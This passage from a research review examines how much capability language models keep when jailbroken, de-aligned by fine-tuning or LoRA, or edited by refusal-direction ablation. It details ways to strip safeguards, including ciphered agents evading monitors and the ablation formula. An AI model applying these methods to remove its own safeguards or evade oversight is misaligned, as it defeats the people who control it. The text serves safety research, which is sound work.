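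Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complex jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small mistakes then compound. They say they did not test this. The wrongly divided shipments in the contraband problem from Nikolić and colleagues may be such a mistake, since the question was in plain English and needed no decoding. But models also make such mistakes without a jailbreak, and one transcript is not enough to establish that the added text caused this one.

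The three explanations rest on different kinds of evidence. The evidence for failed decoding comes from jailbroken models but is correlational. Experiments show that models reason worse in some unfamiliar forms, but they don't show how much of the loss under a typical jailbreak this explains. The idea that a jailbreak competes with the task for capacity is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by experiments on distraction in ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues call for more work on why attacks without a cipher lower accuracy.

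### Whether harder tasks suffer more

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks hurt performance more on harder problems, as they should if small mistakes compound. They measured the jailbreak tax for Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K and on levels 1, 3 and 5 of MATH. The original model's accuracy on these four sets was 93.9%, 90.1%, 77.1% and 44.5%, respectively. The tax did not clearly rise with difficulty, and for PAIR and TAP it was highest on the easy GSM8K problems.

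PAIR's tax was already 91% on GSM8K, so it had little room to rise. A tax of 80% on level 5 would leave an accuracy of about 8.9%, close to the 8.5% left on GSM8K. The tax is smaller on level 5 mainly because the original model did worse there. PAIR can also change the question when it rewrites the prompt, which would lead to wrong answers on easy and hard problems alike. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether mistakes compound.

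Zhu and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks do more damage to tasks that depend more on reasoning. For each benchmark, they calculated a *reasoning gap*, a model's accuracy with the best prompting strategy minus its accuracy when it has to answer immediately. They measured this gap without a jailbreak and averaged it over the models. Accuracy and relative degradation in the table are also averages over the five models, with Opus 4.6 counted both with and without thinking.

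| Benchmark | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Reasoning gap (points) | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.9% | 1.1 | 12.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 63.4% | 6.8 | 11.6% |
| VCT text | 63.7% | 7.5 | 19.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 72.7% | 17.2 | 24.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.5% | 24.7 | 21.8% |

The two benchmarks with the largest reasoning gaps also had the largest losses. Harder benchmarks did not consistently have larger losses. Judged by accuracy, ProtocolQA was the hardest benchmark for these models, but it had the smallest loss. GPQA Diamond was the second easiest, and its loss was almost twice as large.

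A task's difficulty is different from how much it depends on reasoning. Naming the flour in an obscure regional bread is hard, but thinking step by step won't help someone who has never come across it. Scaling a recipe from 4 loaves to 22 is easy, but almost everyone needs to work through it. A distracting prompt would be more likely to cause mistakes on the second task. All the mathematics problems that Nikolić and colleagues used take several steps, so their comparison varied difficulty but included no pure recall questions, and their result is compatible with the Claude result.

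The Claude result is tentative. The rank correlation between reasoning gap and degradation was 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without thinking, 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5. With only five benchmarks, a random ordering would reach at least 0.90 about one time in 24. The three 0.90 correlations are also not independent, because they come from the same questions and attacks. For Opus 4.6 with thinking, which lost only 5.5% on GPQA Diamond, the correlation calculated from the published accuracies is only 0.60. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and note that the benchmarks also differ in subject, question length and answer format.

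Question length could explain some of the loss. CloningScenarios has by far the longest encoded prompts, so its high loss may come from their length rather than from the reasoning it requires. ProtocolQA and the VCT questions have almost the same reasoning gap, yet their losses are 11.6% and 19.3%, so something other than reasoning must also affect the loss.

The low correlation for Haiku 4.5 fits the decoding explanation. It lost between 30% and 40% on every benchmark, which would happen if it often couldn't read the question and so couldn't reason about it. Stronger models can read most of the questions, so their losses may depend more on what they have to do next. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 without thinking scored 56.1% when it had to answer immediately and 85.9% with its best strategy. Under the jailbreaks it averaged 70.9%, about halfway between the two. The attacks may have removed half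 the benefit of reasoning, but the same average could come from a mixture of questions the model read perfectly and questions it couldn't read at all.

A better test would use questions from one subject, similar in length and format, and vary difficulty and the number of reasoning steps separately. Running each question under the same attacks, with and without the plain text supplied, would show whether the attacks disrupt longer chains of reasoning more than shorter ones when the model has read the question correctly.

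## Jailbroken models on multi-step tasks with tools

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a web search or a program that sends email and using the results to choose its next step. The capability losses described so far were measured on single questions or requests. A jailbreak that slightly reduces capability on one question could reduce it much more over a long task, or could have no effect after the first turn.

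### Why single questions may mislead

Errors can accumulate. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that every step has to succeed, and that a jailbreak lowers the chance of success at each step by a fraction *d*. If the steps succeed or fail independently, then

relative loss on the whole task = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If losses compound, a 3% loss per step becomes a 26% loss over ten steps. Opus 4.6 without thinking lost an average of 11.4% on single questions, and the same loss at each step would compound to 38% over four steps. Real agents won't match this calculation exactly. For example, a tool may return an error message that lets the agent correct its mistake, and a long transcript may make later steps harder than early ones.

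The attack also has to keep working until the task is finished. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, point out that jailbroken models often begin to comply and then go back to refusing. In a chat, the user may already have the harmful information by then, but an agent that stops halfway leaves the task incomplete.

Some attacks make a task harder only at the start. When Zhu and colleagues gave an agent an encoded instruction, it decoded the instruction once and did the rest of the task in plain language, so the later steps should have been about as easy as usual. However, a monitoring program could read the plain-language messages and block the run. An attacker who has to avoid a monitor must disguise every step, which makes each one harder.

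### AgentHarm

AgentHarm contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Versions with less detail or an added hint bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight different tools, all simulated, with no effect outside the test. Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote every task as a harmless one on the same topic. Agents rarely refuse the harmless tasks, so scores on those tasks measure how competent an agent is when it doesn't refuse.

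The grader scores each task against a list of conditions written by hand for that task, and an agent that meets only some of them gets partial credit. Suppose an agent has to look up a bakery's address and then email an order for two rye loaves. The grader might check that the agent used both tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for the right bread. An agent that sends a correct order to the wrong address would meet three of the four conditions and score 75% if they count equally. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for rye, so a fluent but useless answer is much less likely to score well than if a judge rated the whole reply.

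Andriushchenko and colleagues tried one fixed jailbreak prompt, originally written for chatbots, on 15 models. The table shows results for seven of the models on the public test tasks. The last two columns leave out runs the agent refused.

| Model | Refusals, before → under attack | Score on all harmful tasks, before → under attack | Score on non-refused harmful tasks, under attack | Score on harmless tasks, no attack |
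|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% → 2.3% | 62.5% → 68.8% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% → 13.6% | 48.4% → 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% → 41.7% | 14.4% → 45.7% | 77.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% → 16.7% | 13.5% → 68.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% → 3.5% | 15.7% → 56.1% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% → 0.0% | 82.2% → 80.5% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
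| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 4.3% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that jailbroken agents largely keep their basic competence. The jailbreak did not make Llama 3.1 405B refuse less often, but where it worked, agents did the harmful tasks nearly as well as the harmless ones. Six of the 15 jailbroken models refused fewer than 5% of the harmful tasks. In relative terms, these six models' scores on harmful tasks ranged from 12.6% lower to 3.6% higher than their scores on harmless tasks, and were about 5% lower on average.

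Some of that 5% may be due to the harmful tasks being harder, not to the jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Mistral models allow a cleaner comparison. They refused few harmful tasks even without an attack, so their scores with and without one cover nearly the same harmful tasks. With the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 62.7% to 61.9%, Mistral Small 2 from 75.8% to 73.0%, and Mistral Large 2 from 83.0% to 80.5%, which are relative losses of between 1% and 4%. This comparison covers only models with little refusal training for the jailbreak to overcome.

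### Who is left after the refusals

When models refuse most tasks, their scores on the remaining tasks can be misleading. On a separate private set of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the harmful tasks it did not refuse was 37.4% without an attack and 80.7% under the jailbreak. The jailbreak probably did not double the model's competence. Without the attack, the model refused 73.5% of the 132 private tasks, so the lower score is based on about 35 tasks, which may have been unusual.

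The Princeton-hosted leaderboard page *AgentHarm Benchmark* shows the same problem in an independent run of the benchmark without any attack. GPT-4o refused 47% of the harmful tasks and scored 82.6% on the rest, compared with 82.7% on harmless tasks. OpenAI's o1 refused 76% and scored 54.9% on the rest, compared with 81.2% on harmless tasks. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88% and scored 92.0% on the rest, compared with 80.5% on harmless tasks.

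Unwillingness can also lower a non-refused score. GPT-4o sometimes started a harmful task but then wrote a respectful message where the task called for an abusive one. The grader deducts credit for this just as it does for a failed tool call, although the agent could clearly have written the abusive message.

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) reduces the selection problem by pairing tasks more closely. It has 250 harmful web tasks, each with a harmless twin in similar wording. One score counts only pairs in which the agent completed the harmless twin, which removes tasks that were beyond its ability. *SafeArena* also sorts runs on harmful tasks into immediate refusals, later refusals, failed attempts and completed tasks. Comparing attacked and unattacked agents on the same pairs, and counting refusals separately from failed attempts, would measure retained capability better than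 AgentHarm's averages do.

Distinguishing refusal from failure still matters for current models. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents, without a jailbreak, on computer tasks whose harm becomes apparent only on the screen. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort took the harmful action in only 0.2% of one group of tasks, but in 93% of the runs it looped until it reached the step limit rather than refusing.

Agents also seem to refuse less than chatbots. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks as plain chat requests, and under the jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of these, compared with 29.5% of the agent versions. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models refused fewer AgentHarm tasks when they had tools available, and fewer still when they had to use them. If agents refuse less, an attacker can use a simpler jailbreak, which will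 probably degrade the model's work less.

### The larger loss in the 2026 test

Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary agent test alongside their single-question experiments. The agent had to complete open-ended biology tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark by calling tools, delegating parts of the work to other agents and combining the results into an answer. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals should explain little of any loss in performance. They tested nine attacks, five of which used ciphers, with 30 tasks per condition.

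The agent scored 58.6% without an attack. The nine attacks lowered this score by an average of 40.0% in relative terms, to about 35%. One simple cipher lowered it by only 1.7%, and the most damaging attack lowered it by 75.6%. All the others, whether or not they used a cipher, lowered it by at least 10%.

Zhu and colleagues compare the agent's 40.0% loss with losses of 8–15% for the same model on single questions. Their published accuracies for the released Opus 4.6 without thinking imply a slightly wider range, from about 4% on ProtocolQA to 17% on GPQA Diamond. The agent's loss is much larger either way, but the agent and single-question results come from different sets of attacks. On single questions, Zhu and colleagues also kept the best of ten prompting strategies, but they report no such search for the agent. Some of the gap may therefore be due to less effort to elicit the agent's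 capability.

The figures are also imprecise because there were only 30 tasks. If scores run from 0 to 100%, the standard error of the 58.6% baseline could be as large as 9 points. A true baseline 9 points lower would reduce the average loss from 40% to 29%, and one 9 points higher would raise it to 48%. The uncertainty is smaller if every condition used the same 30 tasks, since differences in task difficulty would partly cancel out. Even so, a loss of 1.7% can't be distinguished from none with this few tasks.

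Zhu and colleagues themselves give two reasons for caution. They wanted the agent to stay in cipher for the whole run and used a second model to check every turn, but the agent complied in between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure what a fully disguised agent can do. Working entirely in cipher might reduce performance more, and a real monitor would probably have stopped many of these runs. An attacker who faces no monitor could let the agent work in plain language, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much performance the agent would lose in that case.

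The other reason is that the attacks were designed for single replies, and Zhu and colleagues tried only one of many possible ways to adapt them to agents. The poor fit is clearest with the automated attack on deployed filters, which lowered the performance of Opus 4.6 with thinking by only about 2% on single questions but lowered the agent's performance much more. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the attack text overriding the agent's task instructions, not to a loss of ability, and expect that a determined attacker would fix this problem. Models jailbroken with better attacks could therefore retain much more than 60% of their baseline score.

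### What the two tests can show together

The average loss was about 5% in AgentHarm and 40% in the later test, even though the later model is far more capable. Almost everything about the two tests differs, which may explain the gap.

| | AgentHarm | Zhu and colleagues' agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 chat models from 2024 or earlier | Helpful-only Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | One prompt, no cipher | Nine, five of them ciphers |
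| Tasks | Relatively easy, in 11 categories of harm | Open-ended biology research |
| Comparison | Harmful tasks under attack, harmless tasks without | Biology tasks with and without attack |
| Can refusals affect the result? | Yes | Probably very little |

In both tests, at least one attack barely reduced the agent's capability, so a jailbroken model does not necessarily lose much just because a task has many steps. In the 2026 test, some attacks impaired an agent far more than they impaired a model answering exam questions. Accumulating errors could explain this difference, but confusion about the agent's instructions or the difficulty of writing in cipher could explain it equally well.

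AgentHarm could easily have missed errors that accumulate across steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues call its tasks relatively easy, and the average task uses between three and four tools. Partial credit also hides such errors, because an agent that fails only the last of four grading conditions keeps most of its score even if that failure ruins the task.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running both sets of attacks on both sets of tasks, using one model and recording whether each step succeeded. If the AgentHarm prompt also caused a large loss on the biology tasks, the likely cause would be the length and difficulty of the work, whereas almost no loss would point to the attacks. Until someone does this, the 40% is better read as the average loss from nine imperfectly adapted attacks than as the usual loss from jailbreaking an agent. An attacker would choose whichever attack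 gets past the safeguards with the least loss of capability, and neither test measures how well a model performs difficult tasks under that attack.

### Agents with their refusals removed

A de-aligned model needs no special prompt, so someone who has the model's weights doesn't have to keep an attack going. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, removed the refusal direction from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Both models then did slightly worse on harmless agent tasks, but the drop was not statistically significant. On 28 harmful tasks, refusals and other failures fell to two for each model. This is weak evidence that the edit left competence intact, because the test was small and relied on the agent's own report to count some tasks as successes.

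*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four official chat models with de-aligned versions made by third parties. Each model had 150 runs as an agent looking for known flaws in small pieces of software inside an isolated environment. An evidence score from 0 to 5 measured whether the agent read the right file and named the relevant details in its report.

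| Model | Success, official → de-aligned | Evidence score, official → de-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 3.27 → 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% → 10.7% | 1.64 → 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 3.17 → 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0.0% | 2.80 → 0.21 |

The Gemma results are weak evidence that refusal training had been holding back the official models, because the official 31B model never refused in these runs and the de-aligned Gemma models were also better at ordinary coding tasks. David and Gervais warn that de-aligned versions may differ from the originals in more than their refusals. In contrast, the de-aligned Llama failed 124 of its 150 runs because it could not use the tools properly, compared with 35 for the official model. The difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance.

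David and Gervais also gave the official 31B model a jailbreak-style prompt. On a subset of ten tasks, it succeeded in none of 50 runs, but it had also succeeded in none without the prompt, so the jailbreak could not have lowered its success rate. On the same subset, the de-aligned version's successes rose from 5 to 10 out of 50 when the software around the model corrected some of its malformed tool calls.

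*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction made one Gemma model produce garbled output on harmful tasks with tools, and warns against mistaking this damage for a safety gain. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft study of models that make repeated bets, edited Gemma and Qwen models bet on a rise 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, respectively. Neither the edited nor the original models showed real skill at the task, so the edit changed their choices without making them better or worse at it.

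## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which can remove its refusals. The resulting de-aligned model needs no special prompt, so any loss of capability comes from its changed weights, and researchers can measure that loss with ordinary benchmarks.

### Why refusals can go while other abilities stay

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a set of examples more probable. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about baking. The model still has what it learned about flour, yeast and ovens in pretraining, but it now assigns most of the probability to refusals. Fine-tuning it on examples in which an assistant answers such questions shifts probability back to answers. The examples don't have to teach the model about baking, because once the model starts a recipe, it can complete it from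 what it already knows.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence for this account. The researchers de-aligned eight open chat models with a small set of English examples, then tested them on three categories of harmful request that the examples had left out. Before the training, the models gave answers that broke the safety rules to between 0% and 25.5% of these requests. Afterwards, every model did so for at least 98%. The de-aligned Llama 2-Chat 13B also answered 98.5% of the requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French. So few examples could hardly have taught the model new subjects in new languages, and must mainly have changed whether it answers. However, these rates measure willingness to answer and don't show whether the answers were any good.

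The change to the weights can also be small. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, the adapted layer computes

*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

Training changes only *A* and *B*, which are long, thin matrices. For example, a *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 10 and *A* is 10 by 1,000, training adjusts 20,000 numbers, and the addition can alter the layer's output in at most ten independent directions.

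A small update can still reduce capability, because a few directions may matter to many tasks. Yang and colleagues adjusted all of their models' weights and found little loss on average, so an update doesn't have to be small to preserve capability. The content of the training examples seems to matter more than the number of weights changed.

### How fine-tuning can damage a model

A model learns to imitate its examples, including their faults. If the example answers about baking are vague or wrong, it may learn to be vague or wrong. If they all have the same form, it may use that form for everything. Long training makes this worse through *overfitting*, in which the model fits its examples so closely that it does worse on anything else. Older skills may also fade, because training on new examples does nothing to maintain them. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

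In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on three kinds of data through OpenAI's own service. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to harmful requests. The last column gives the share of these answers that received the worst harmfulness rating, which GPT-4 was to give only when an answer fully carried out the request.

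| Data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo | MT-Bench | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | about 0–6%, depending on the instructions |
| Openly harmful examples | 7.46 | 91.8% |
| Examples that are not openly harmful but are meant to remove refusals | 6.62 | 87.3% |
| Ordinary instruction data | 6.68 | 31.8% |

The openly harmful examples removed the most refusals and did the least damage to general ability. The ordinary data removed fewer refusals but did far more damage, so becoming willing to answer can't by itself explain the loss. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found the drop after ordinary data unsurprising, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's high score came from careful instruction training and reinforcement learning, and further training on another instruction dataset could easily undo some of that work.

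Too much training can also lower the quality of harmful answers. When the same team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for longer on the ordinary data, the share of fully harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 23.0%. They suggest that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too. Yang and colleagues similarly found that as they increased the amount of harmful training data, Llama 2-Chat 13B became more harmful but scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

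### Benchmark scores from 2023

Early studies mostly found that models lost little capability when fine-tuned to stop refusing. Yang and colleagues gave eight models six standard tests before and after de-aligning them. The table shows results for seven of the models on three of the tests, and their averages across all six. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | Average of six tests |
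|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 46.6 → 47.0 | 26.1 → 25.7 | 40.2 → 39.8 | 47.2 → 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 54.6 → 54.5 | 43.1 → 40.6 | 49.7 → 48.6 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Falcon-Instruct 7B | 26.0 → 26.3 | 3.6 → 4.4 | 27.2 → 20.8 | 35.0 → 35.6 |
| InternLM-Chat 7B | 51.7 → 51.5 | 33.4 → 32.9 | 20.6 → 26.1 | 46.2 → 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2-Chat 7B | 53.8 → 53.6 | 33.2 → 32.4 | 35.7 → 43.6 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
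| Baichuan 2-Chat 13B | 57.3 → 57.1 | 57.3 → 54.3 | 41.3 → 49.6 | 57.1 → 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.3 → 50.8 | 23.7 → 21.3 | 43.3 → 43.4 | 49.5 → 48.5 |

No average fell by more than a point, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly kept their abilities. But the results differed somewhat between tests. Scores on MMLU, which mainly requires knowledge, changed by half a point at most. On GSM8K, which requires several steps of arithmetic, six of the seven models scored lower, by up to 3 points. Chance could explain most of these drops individually, but so many in the same direction suggest a slight real loss.

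Scores on BIG-Bench Hard changed more, rising by up to 8 points and falling by up to 6. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have restricted some models, an effect known as an alignment tax, and that fine-tuning restored the lost ability. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning changed how the models wrote their final answers, which would affect scores because the test credits only exact matches.

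In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) de-aligned Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. They estimated that the computing time to pretrain the model had cost about $550,000. On eight benchmarks, the de-aligned version performed similarly to the original, though slightly worse on most. A person also rated its answers to harmful requests, which on average fell between moderately and very helpful. Its average rating was higher than that of a public model built on Llama 2 13B without guardrails, partly because that model refused more often and refusals scored zero.

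Lermen and colleagues tested the largest model of this group, Llama 2-Chat 70B. After fine-tuning, its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. The de-aligned version refused fewer than 1% of the prompts in each of two harmful sets. The gains are too small to show that the model improved, but a large loss of the abilities these tests measure is unlikely.

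### What multiple-choice scores can miss

In MMLU and HellaSwag, a model chooses between given answers. Yang and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without having it write anything, so a model that could no longer write a clear paragraph could still get full marks. They also compared written answers to ordinary requests, using GPT-4 and a model trained to predict human preferences, and found no obvious difference.

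*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that harmful fine-tuning lowered Llama 2-Chat 7B's MT-Bench rating from 7.16 to 6.02, a relative loss of 16%. Its multiple-choice scores fell much less, from 51.19% to 51.11% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and from 45.81% to 44.32% on MMLU. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have concluded that fine-tuning barely reduced the model's capability. Wang and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting as the cause but did not test this.

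Removing refusals by fine-tuning can harm yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers more than written ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on openly harmful examples and tested it on seven tasks from LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. It did worse than the original model on all four tasks with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, falling from 70.9% to 59.8% on one of them. It did better on all three tasks that called for freer answers, rising from 3.8% to 7.5% on one that asked for a legal citation. When the researchers asked for ten court cases relevant to fair use in copyright law, the de-aligned model listed real ones, while the original invented hypothetical cases.

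Qi, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the effect on a task depends on how well the original training or the fine-tuning data represented it. The harmful examples were written replies, which may have favoured writing over one-word answers. The evidence covers only seven tasks and one model, so this explanation is only plausible. It implies that a single benchmark can't establish how much capability a model has lost through fine-tuning.

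### Incoherent answers and unreliable verdicts

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue that a safety score means little unless researchers also check that the model can still do useful work. They fine-tuned four small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, on harmless data. Four of their five datasets had answers that a program could check, including GSM8K and ARC, the science test that includes ARC-Challenge. They then gave each model 1,840 safety questions.

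As a measure of coherence, they calculated the perplexity of the replies with GPT-2, an old and small language model. For a reply of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to token *i* after seeing the ones before it. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Higher values mean less predictable text, which often means less coherent text.

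Many models that had learned to answer ARC questions with a letter, or reading questions with "true" or "false", answered the safety questions the same way. One version of Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for help with a serious crime with the single word "FALSE". Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked this reply as unsafe, although it could not have helped anyone.

Such mistakes can make a damaged model look dangerous. Across versions of Qwen3 4B, the share of replies to safety questions that Llama Guard classified as harmful tended to rise with perplexity. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies of versions with high perplexity, they found largely incoherent text, often a single character. After the model was trained on ARC, its accuracy on that test rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, and its share of replies classified as harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.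 Those two increases alone would make the model seem both more capable and more willing to do harm.

The model still had its science knowledge, since it scored higher than before when it only had to answer with a single letter. It had at least partly lost the habit of writing an answer. Such a model could score well on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge even if it could not write usable instructions.

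Perplexity can show that a model has stopped writing normal sentences, but it doesn't measure whether what the model writes is correct. A fluent recipe with the wrong oven temperature would have low perplexity, and an unusual but correct technical answer might have high perplexity.

### Compliance is not the same as harmfulness

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared two ways of judging coherent replies from models they had trained on general instructions. They used Llama Guard to measure *harmfulness*, whether the content was unsafe, and an evaluator from SORRY-Bench to measure *compliance*, whether the reply directly helped with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher, which suggests that some replies helped with a request without containing anything unsafe. For example, a model may answer a dubious request with general advice and a warning.

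For Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness sometimes fell during training while compliance rose. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because larger models write more coherent replies. The results also depended on which questions were used. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B seemed much safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on another set.

With longer training, harmfulness generally rose at first and then fell. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the fall as a recovery of the model's safety behaviour and say its cause is unclear. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had attributed a similar fall to a loss of ability. A model that has started refusing again may still be capable, while one that has overfitted may not be. Counting refusals, incoherent replies and competent harmful replies separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

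None of the 2026 models had been deliberately de-aligned, so the study doesn't show that attackers usually end up with incoherent models. It also measured accuracy mainly on the task each model had trained for. Its criticism still applies to deliberately de-aligned models, because researchers often judge them with the same kinds of automated evaluators.

### Newer models and developers' fine-tuning services

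By January 2024, developers were increasingly letting users fine-tune models, and Stanford HAI (2024) published a policy brief on the risks that month. Users of these services never receive the weights, and the developer can screen their training data.

*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports scores before and after de-alignment for ten models, including five from OpenAI. GSM8K accuracy fell in eight of the ten models, by an average of about 2 points across all ten. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4o fell from 90.2% to 89.4%, GPT-4.1 from 88.3% to 85.7%, GPT-4.1 mini from 92.4% to 88.6% and GPT-4o mini from 87.2% to 82.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 68.8% to 69.2%. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning had no significant effect on general ability, and some scores on other tests went up. But GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on GSM8K rose by half, from 7.6% to 11.4%, and a loss like this could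 compound over a long calculation.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B, an open model that can reason at length before it answers, fell from 91.2% to 89.7% on GSM8K and from 77.4% to 76.9% on MMLU. A version of Llama 3 8B from DeepSeek, which is known for reasoning models, lost 1.8 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU. These results give no sign that fine-tuning ruins reasoning, but the grade-school mathematics in GSM8K needs only a few steps, so they are weak evidence about problems that take pages of work.

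The Qwen3 8B scores also cast doubt on some of the gains in the June 2026 study. In that study, the same model scored only 44.4% on GSM8K before ordinary fine-tuning on similar problems and 76.8% afterward. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated some models because of differences in answer format. Most of the apparent improvement may have come from learning the expected format, and that gain could even have hidden a loss of mathematical ability.

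### When fine-tuning is nearly free

An attacker who has the weights can make several versions of a model, test them and keep the best. *TamperBench* (2026) imitates this choice for 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack method, it searched many versions and selected the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had fallen by no more than 10% in relative terms. A model that began at 50% could therefore fall to 45% and still qualify. The 10% is a limit the researchers chose, not a typical loss. Because the attacker can discard failures, the average damage across many attempts overstates the damage to the version a patient attacker would keep.

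Selection is harder through a developer's fine-tuning service, where each attempt costs money and the developer may reject the data. If screening blocks openly harmful data, an attacker may also have to use data that damages the model more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that were not openly harmful lowered its MT-Bench score by 1.38 points, compared with 0.54 for openly harmful ones. This is one comparison from 2023, and OpenAI's screening at the time stopped neither dataset.

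Fine-tuning therefore reduces capability least when the training is brief, the example answers are competent and varied, and the attacker can choose among versions. Under those conditions, the loss on tests of knowledge is usually a point or two. The small losses that Nikolić and colleagues measured when they trained a model to resume answering mathematics questions fit this pattern, although that training could also have improved its mathematics. The loss is much less predictable when the data are narrow, the training is long, or the task calls for extended writing or careful calculation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, released in 2025 for comparing models with and without safeguards, includes tests of open-ended answers to harmless questions, on which fine-tuning preserved quality less well than removing the refusal direction did.

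A strong model that loses noticeable capability may still be more dangerous than an intact weak one. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.46 on MT-Bench, still well ahead of the official Llama 2-Chat 70B at 6.86. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 models increased with model size once their safeguards were removed.

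## Removing refusals by editing activations or weights

Someone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals without further training, by editing its internal calculations. This approach dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on a single direction in each model's activations.

An activation is the vector, often thousands of numbers long, that a model uses to represent a token at a given layer. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from these vectors, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

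The edit didn't always remove refusals completely. The edited Llama 2 7B carried out 79.9% of a set of harmful requests when it received no other instructions, but only 22.6% when it also received its standard system prompt, which included instructions to be safe.

### What the edit removes

Let *x* be an activation and *r* an arrow of length 1 pointing in the refusal direction. The edit replaces *x* with

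*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r* · *x*)

The dot product *r* · *x* multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results, which gives how far *x* extends along *r*. Subtracting that much of *r* from *x* leaves nothing along *r*. The edit does this for every token at every layer, whether or not the request is harmful. Someone can apply the edit while the model runs or build it permanently into the weights. Arditi and colleagues show that the two versions are mathematically equivalent.

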